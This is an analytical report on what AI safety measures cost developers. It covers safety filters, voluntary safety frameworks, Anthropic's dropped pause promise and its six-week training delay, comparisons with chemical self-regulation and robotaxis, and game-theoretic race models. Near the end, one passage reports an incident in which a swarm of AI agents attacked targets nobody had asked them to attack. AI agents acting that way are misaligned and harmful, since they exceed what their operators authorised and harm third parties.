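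| Nearly neutral | Assessing conversations after the answer | A few words of extra output |
| Only costs | Broad filters that block many harmless requests | 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench; professional biology research blocked |
| Only costs | Crude training to refuse | 7 to 31 points lower on reasoning tests |

As with green technology, safety measures improve the product when they benefit its buyer. The measures in the last four rows mainly protect other people, and the best a developer can usually hope for from them is a cost close to zero.

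A safety measure's effect on a product can change over time. Anthropic's weapons filters went from a noticeable drawback to nearly neutral within about a year, and the biology filter has started to improve in the same way. New capabilities have the opposite effect, because each one may need a new filter that will probably be too broad at first. This gives regulators another reason to prefer performance standards, since a rule requiring a particular filter would lock in the drawbacks of today's version.

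### How long did the pioneer's lead last?

OpenAI's technical lead in preference training was brief. Ouyang and colleagues published the InstructGPT method in March 2022, including the equations and the amount of data used. Anthropic published its own version the following month. By February 2023, *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* already treated InstructGPT as the established approach and proposed an alternative. Meta used preference training for Llama 2 that July and let almost anyone download the model. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, also had a training stage meant to make it more helpful and less harmful.

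Experienced staff also spread the method. Two of the researchers behind InstructGPT, Amanda Askell and Christiano, had already left OpenAI when the paper came out, and Askell had gone to Anthropic. Leike, who had helped lead the project, joined Anthropic in 2024. OpenAI still turned its early start into a very popular product, ChatGPT, which it trained in much the same way and released in November 2022. Any lasting advantage from that early start lies in OpenAI's customers and reputation, since its rivals soon had the method.

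Newer safety methods are no harder to copy. The data for DirectRefusal and SafeChain are free to download. Anthropic has published the design of its filters and trained the first ones on examples that a model generated from written rules, so a rival doesn't need secret data to build something similar. A rival would find it harder to reproduce the months of real traffic that show which harmless requests a filter wrongly blocks, though even that experience loses value when a new model needs new filters.

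Ouyang and colleagues wanted others to copy their safety technique, but worried that developers might not adopt one with a high tax, and presented theirs as having a low tax. Copying also limits what a pioneer can gain. Rivals quickly adopt measures that improve a product, so the pioneer soon loses its advantage. They have little commercial reason to adopt measures that only cost money, so a developer that blocks most biology questions may keep bearing that cost alone as long as no rule makes its competitors do the same.

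## Do AI companies that bind themselves early gain trust and influence?

Cautious customers and employees may prefer a developer that pays for a safeguard its rivals skip, or lawmakers may turn its practices into rules that bind those rivals too. AI developers began publishing detailed safety promises in 2023, so there is now some evidence on whether they keep these promises and what they gain.

### What have developers promised?

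The main voluntary obligation is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules on the tests and safeguards its most capable models need before further training or release. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul later that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and by early 2025 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had at least a draft.

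Under most frameworks, the developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and decides in advance which safeguards it would require. The developer then tests new models for that ability. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for such weapons, so it released the model with stronger security and filters. Some developers also let outsiders, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test their models.

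The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is less voluntary, because the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission), signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that they can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

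| Position in September 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters (transparency, copyright, safety and security) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Declined to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba |

Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The list has since become shorter, but the big American companies are still on it. Hajdari reports that these companies signed because they wanted to keep their access to the European market. That is a good reason to sign, but it makes a signature poor evidence that a company is unusually careful.

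### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy contained the most demanding promise. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet.

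Time magazine reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Other parts of the policy became more demanding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a public roadmap of safety goals and reports on the risks of the company's models, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to increase the "transparency and accountability" of its decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic had adopted by July, keeps the same main parts.

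Anthropic gave up the promise that could have hurt its business the most and added others that mostly require staff time. OpenAI had already made its own requirements conditional in April 2025, when it announced that it might adjust them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both changes make commercial sense. A developer that pauses alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so an unconditional promise to pause is worth making only if it persuades them to make the same promise, and they had not done so.

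The change also made other companies' promises less believable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Calling them all worthless may go too far, since Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026 without having promised to. But customers can't rely on the company to repeat a voluntary delay.

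### Unenforced promises in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have a much longer record of such promises. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made compulsory for its members in 1989. Members promised to keep reducing pollution, and their chief executives signed a self-assessment every year. Until 2002 the programme required no outside checks, and it had no penalties for members that fell short.

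Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of the Responsible Care program with other American chemical companies, using data on about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Members tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than similar companies. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. Toxic emissions fell by nearly half industry-wide, so members could truthfully advertise progress that non-members were also making.

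This comparison has a selection problem, since companies may have joined because they found it hard to cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve it in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking at why companies joined. Suppose officials in New Jersey press a company to clean up its plant there. Joining now costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nobody has pressed that plant to clean up. If membership works, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners didn't join.

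Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no such improvement in data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In several of their estimates, membership raised toxic air pollution per worker by 7–9%, which is more than the average plant's yearly reduction of about 6%.

Responsible Care members' plants now undergo outside audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) puts the number at nearly 1,200 and reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Only a comparison with non-members could show whether the programme caused the fall. King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with a similar programme for American nuclear power stations. Another researcher had judged the nuclear programme highly successful, but a government regulator backed it and could punish companies for not cooperating.

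Frontier safety frameworks started out much like Responsible Care, with companies writing their own rules and judging their own compliance. The EU code has a regulator behind it, but a signature can still mislead. Months after xAI signed the safety chapter, its chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. (The chapter is mostly about catastrophic risks, so this didn't necessarily break its terms.)

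### Do customers and staff reward a careful developer?

Anthropic is the obvious company to examine because it published the first framework and has built its reputation on safety. By its own figures, its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $30 billion that April.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. But Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and profits if people believe these numbers. Its survey may also have included too many companies with ties to the firm, which could be more likely to buy from Anthropic.

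Even accurate figures wouldn't show that customers were paying for safety. Menlo found that Anthropic was especially strong in programming, where a customer can quickly see whether the code works. A bank's spending adds to Anthropic's revenue whether the bank chose Claude because it writes good code or because it trusts the company. Safety work can also improve a model, as training on human preferences did, and then the two reasons can't be fully separated.

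A better test is a time when Anthropic's reputation changed but its models didn't. This happened twice in one week of February 2026, in opposite directions. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on the 24th. On the 26th it publicly refused to give the US Defense Department unrestricted lawful use of Claude, and that weekend Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store. The refusal is the most likely cause, though some new users may simply have heard of Claude for the first time. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next two months, so few business customers can have been buying Claude because of the pause commitment.

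Anthropic also seems good at attracting and keeping staff. In 2025 SignalFire, another venture capital firm, estimated that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. It also estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Some moved because of safety, as Jan Leike said he did. But they also had a financial reason to join, since Anthropic's employees own shares and the company's value was rising fast.

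Employees who join for safety reasons may also leave for them. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Digital Market Reports wrote in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Two resignations are not an exodus, but a company's reputation suffers most when the people best able to judge its promises leave.

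### A promise that lost a customer

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that a safety limit can also make a buyer trust a company less. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept them. After Anthropic refused, he declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

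Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California called a parallel designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under a different law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case.

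Anthropic's direct loss was small. Its 2025 contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, about 1.4% of a year's revenue at the February 2026 rate. The ban could cost it more indirectly, because other companies also can't use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic's refusal also created an opening for its main rival, OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the department within about a day of Hegseth's deadline.

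Anthropic's reputation didn't protect it from regulators either. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A subpoena doesn't mean either company broke the law. But the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, so a company with a detailed safety policy gives the agency more to check than one that has promised nothing.

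### Waymo and Cruise

Driverless taxis are a clearer test of whether trust is worth money, because crashes are visible and regulators can stop a company from operating. The two companies running them in San Francisco in 2023 were Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors (GM).

Waymo and Cruise both published safety data voluntarily. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* came out in February 2023 and called for "greater transparency across the industry". Cruise released similar figures for its first million driverless miles about two months later. As long as the news was good, a customer could not have told from these reports which company was more honest.

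On 2 October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among its reasons. Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*).

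Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The lost time cost far more than that payment. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion since 2016 (Reuters, *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*, 2024).

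The scandal wasn't the only reason GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM cited the cost of expanding and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* notes that Cruise was already resuming operations. But Waymo had expanded in the intervening year, which largely explains why the market had become more competitive.

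By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it provided about 357,000 rides a week in California, by Hubbard's calculation (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars there carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles, so the service may not yet be profitable despite its popularity.

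Waymo has kept publishing its safety record. Over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. The two figures together imply the totals:

841 / 0.82 ≈ 1,026 crashes expected of human drivers

1,026 − 841 = 185 crashes involving Waymo

Quartz reports that the research has passed peer review and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, but that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's record is still too short to draw many conclusions about deaths. American drivers average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause only about three over the distance in Waymo's record.

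Waymo's success isn't all due to trust. It began as a Google project in 2009, has a rich parent company and may have had better technology. The comparison is also stronger evidence that hiding a failure is ruinous than that publishing good results helps. Still, Waymo's record could be a lasting advantage, because a competitor can copy a safety policy quickly but needs years to drive 270 million miles.

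Even this record has limits. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that may illegally pass stopped school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had fixed the fault.

A chatbot developer would find it harder to build such a record. It replaces its models so often that much of the record would describe products it no longer sells, and outsiders can't count its failures as easily as car crashes. Waymo and Cruise also needed permits, which gave California a way to punish dishonesty quickly. Chatbots don't need permits in the United States, so no American agency can punish their developers by suspending one.

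### Who gained when company rules became law?

Anthropic and the other early adopters clearly influenced the law. Within about two years of the first framework, the EU code asked signatories to write one, and California's SB 53 made publishing one a legal duty for large developers from January 2026. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission describes its safety chapter as "state-of-the-art practices". Hardly anyone except the leading developers had such practices, so the drafters built on theirs.

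Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and argued that it would formalise what leading developers already did. Anthropic gained little from the law because its main rivals had already published frameworks, so the law cost them about as little as it cost Anthropic. Like the firm in the invented example that pays 30 to go first, Anthropic bet that rivals would later face the same duty. They did, but by then its head start had almost disappeared.

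A law that made every developer pause when its safeguards fell behind would have helped Anthropic much more, because Anthropic could then have kept its own promise without putting itself at a disadvantage. SB 53 has no such rule. It also lets developers revise their frameworks if they explain why, so Anthropic could drop its pause commitment eight weeks after the law took effect. The EU code comes closer, since signatories agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

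Signing the code brings some continuing influence. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have joined a task force for signatories that coordinates guidance and research on the code, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Meta is not a member because it did not sign. But every company that signs gets this benefit, whether it wrote the first framework or copied one later.

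Anthropic's support for regulation also made it enemies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If that was the strategy, it hasn't worked very well, because SB 53 mostly spares the start-ups it would have been meant to hold back.

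## How much ground does an AI developer lose by going first?

Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause, but nine months later it delayed a training run anyway. Such a delay could be a precaution that loses the developer little ground, or it could give less careful rivals an advantage, depending on how close those rivals are and how they respond.

### A race in which caution can lose

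*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

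A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity", a measure of how much the team minds losing.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1, team B has 0.8, both have an enmity of 0.5, and both know these values. If A chooses total safety, its score is 0. B can then win by choosing a safety of 0.7, which gives it a score of 0.1. B's expected payoff is 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it lets A win. A's caution loses it the race and raises the chance of disaster from zero to 30%.

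A can retake the lead by cutting its own safety to 0.85, B can cut again, and so on. They stop when A reaches 0.4. To win from there, B would have to go below 0.2, and it can already expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting A win. In general, the leader's safety ends up at the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

| A's lead in capability | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
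| 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |

A wins in every row, but it can afford to be careful only if it is far ahead.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowledge can also make the race more dangerous, since the chance of disaster with two teams falls from 67% to 50% if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own.

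AI developers know roughly how they rank against each other. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. When the gap is zero, the formula predicts that neither company takes any precautions. Both take some, so the formula must leave out something important.

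### When can developers afford to cooperate?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that the AI race may have no finish line, with developers competing indefinitely to stay ahead. A company that loses six weeks in such a race is six weeks behind, but it hasn't lost everything. Being first may also be worth less than developers think, because followers can learn from the leader. If so, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

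Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, still thought competition could push safety below the level that the companies themselves would prefer. They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- A careful company loses little if the others don't follow.
- A careless company gains little from the others' caution.
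- They all lose a lot if nobody is careful.

A short delay meets the third condition much better than an open-ended pause. If rivals don't follow, the developer can resume work after a few weeks and will know more about their intentions.

Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which race each other to market too, don't cut safety as far as they can. They answered that liability, regulation and customers have raised the minimum to an acceptable level. The two-team example shows what a legal minimum could do. If the law requires total safety from both teams, A scores 0 and B scores −0.2, so A wins without any risk of disaster. A's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 1 and B's from 0.2 to 0.5, so even the loser is better off than in the unregulated race.

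### How a weak rule can lower safety

A legal minimum for safety can backfire if it applies to the wrong company. For many AI products, one company develops a general model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how the two companies divide the safety work.

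In the simplest version, the developer moves first and raises the product's safety to some level. The specialist then raises it further. The product's revenue equals its final safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

| Rule | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
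|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule in the second row requires slightly less safety than the companies would have provided anyway, yet it changes what the developer does. Once the law forces the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can do no safety work and leave the specialist to pay for all of it. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it accepts. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire. A rule set at or above the unregulated safety level can't backfire.

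The rules in the third row make both companies richer. They could not have agreed on this privately, because without a law the developer could not trust the specialist to keep its promise. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.313 by stopping at 0.75, and only 0.25 by going on to 1. If the specialist stopped at 0.75, the developer would be left with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement.

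This favorable result depends heavily on customers paying for safety. If the safeguard mostly protects people other than the customers, as weapons filters do, revenue doesn't rise with safety and stricter rules only add costs. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out rival developers, so it shows that the companies do better than they would with no rule, not that they gain on a competitor. The backfiring depends on the developer moving first and knowing that the specialist must make up any shortfall.

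The EU's AI Act places duties on both general developers and specialists, but the EU has postponed most of those for high-risk uses, which often fall on specialists. For now, the EU therefore mainly regulates general developers. In a numerical example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that this approach raised safety slightly.

### What are six weeks worth?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the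 delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". He wrote that the top American developers are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores of the best closed models. The closest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

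| Competitor | Distance behind the leaders | Share of it that six weeks would use up |
|---|---|---|
| Other leading American developers | Rarely more than a few months | At least 46%, if "a few" means three |
| Best open-weight model, overall | 93 days | 45% |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 20–23% |
| Chinese developers | Rarely more than 6–12 months | At least 12–23% |

These shares are right only if a six-week delay in pretraining makes the finished model six weeks late. The real delay could be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the delay was no real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for later stages of training. Outsiders can't easily check this.

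The delay could also set Anthropic back more than its length suggests. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to safety work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate. If so, losing six weeks now would be equivalent to losing about twelve weeks at the historical rate.

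In money, the loss looks bearable because Anthropic's current models remain on sale. Suppose the next model would raise revenue by 20%, an invented figure. At the April 2026 rate of $30 billion a year, releasing it six weeks late would cost

$30 billion × 0.2 × 6/52 ≈ $0.7 billion

That is about 2% of a year's revenue. The loss would be larger if customers switched to a rival and stayed there.

Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic still shared first place on Epoch AI's index that month. But a developer can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so holding back a release probably sets it back less than delaying training for the same length of time.

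### Why the world gains only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2–3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

The estimate of two or three days measures how much Anthropic's six-week delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities, not how much ground Anthropic lost to its rivals. Anthropic could stop for a year and fall far behind without changing that date at all, if a rival were going to develop those capabilities first. If every developer stopped for a year, the date would move a long way, but none of them would lose ground to another. The estimate also doesn't measure whether Anthropic used the six weeks to make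 its model safer, which was the purpose of the delay.

Anthropic's other new restriction may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60–90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5–5 months.

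*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures are very uncertain because they depend on how much AI will speed up its own development.

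### What would make going first cheaper?

A law that delayed every developer equally would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, as Porter argued about pollution rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes an American law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with access similar to employees', and would limit the speed of development. But an American law would not slow developers in China.

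Amodei thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China. Lifland differs from them mainly on how much time safety needs. A lead of 6–12 months easily covers a 90-day wait, but not a delay of several years.

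A single company can also be more careful if it has a large lead, but it has to race to get one. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify this.

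A serious accident at another company could suddenly change how much ground a developer loses by going first, because such an accident makes rivals more willing to accept limits and lawmakers more willing to impose them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down.

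An accident can also delay the company responsible for far longer than caution would have. The American ban on Boeing's 737 MAX lasted 20 months, more than fourteen times as long as Anthropic's delay. If an AI developer faced a similar ban after an accident, a six-week precaution would save time on average if it cut the chance of that accident by more than about 7 percentage points. The careful developer would also gain ground when a rival had an accident, provided the authorities stopped only that rival, as California did with Cruise. If they halted all frontier training, the careful developer would gain only if it could meet the new requirements sooner than its rivals.
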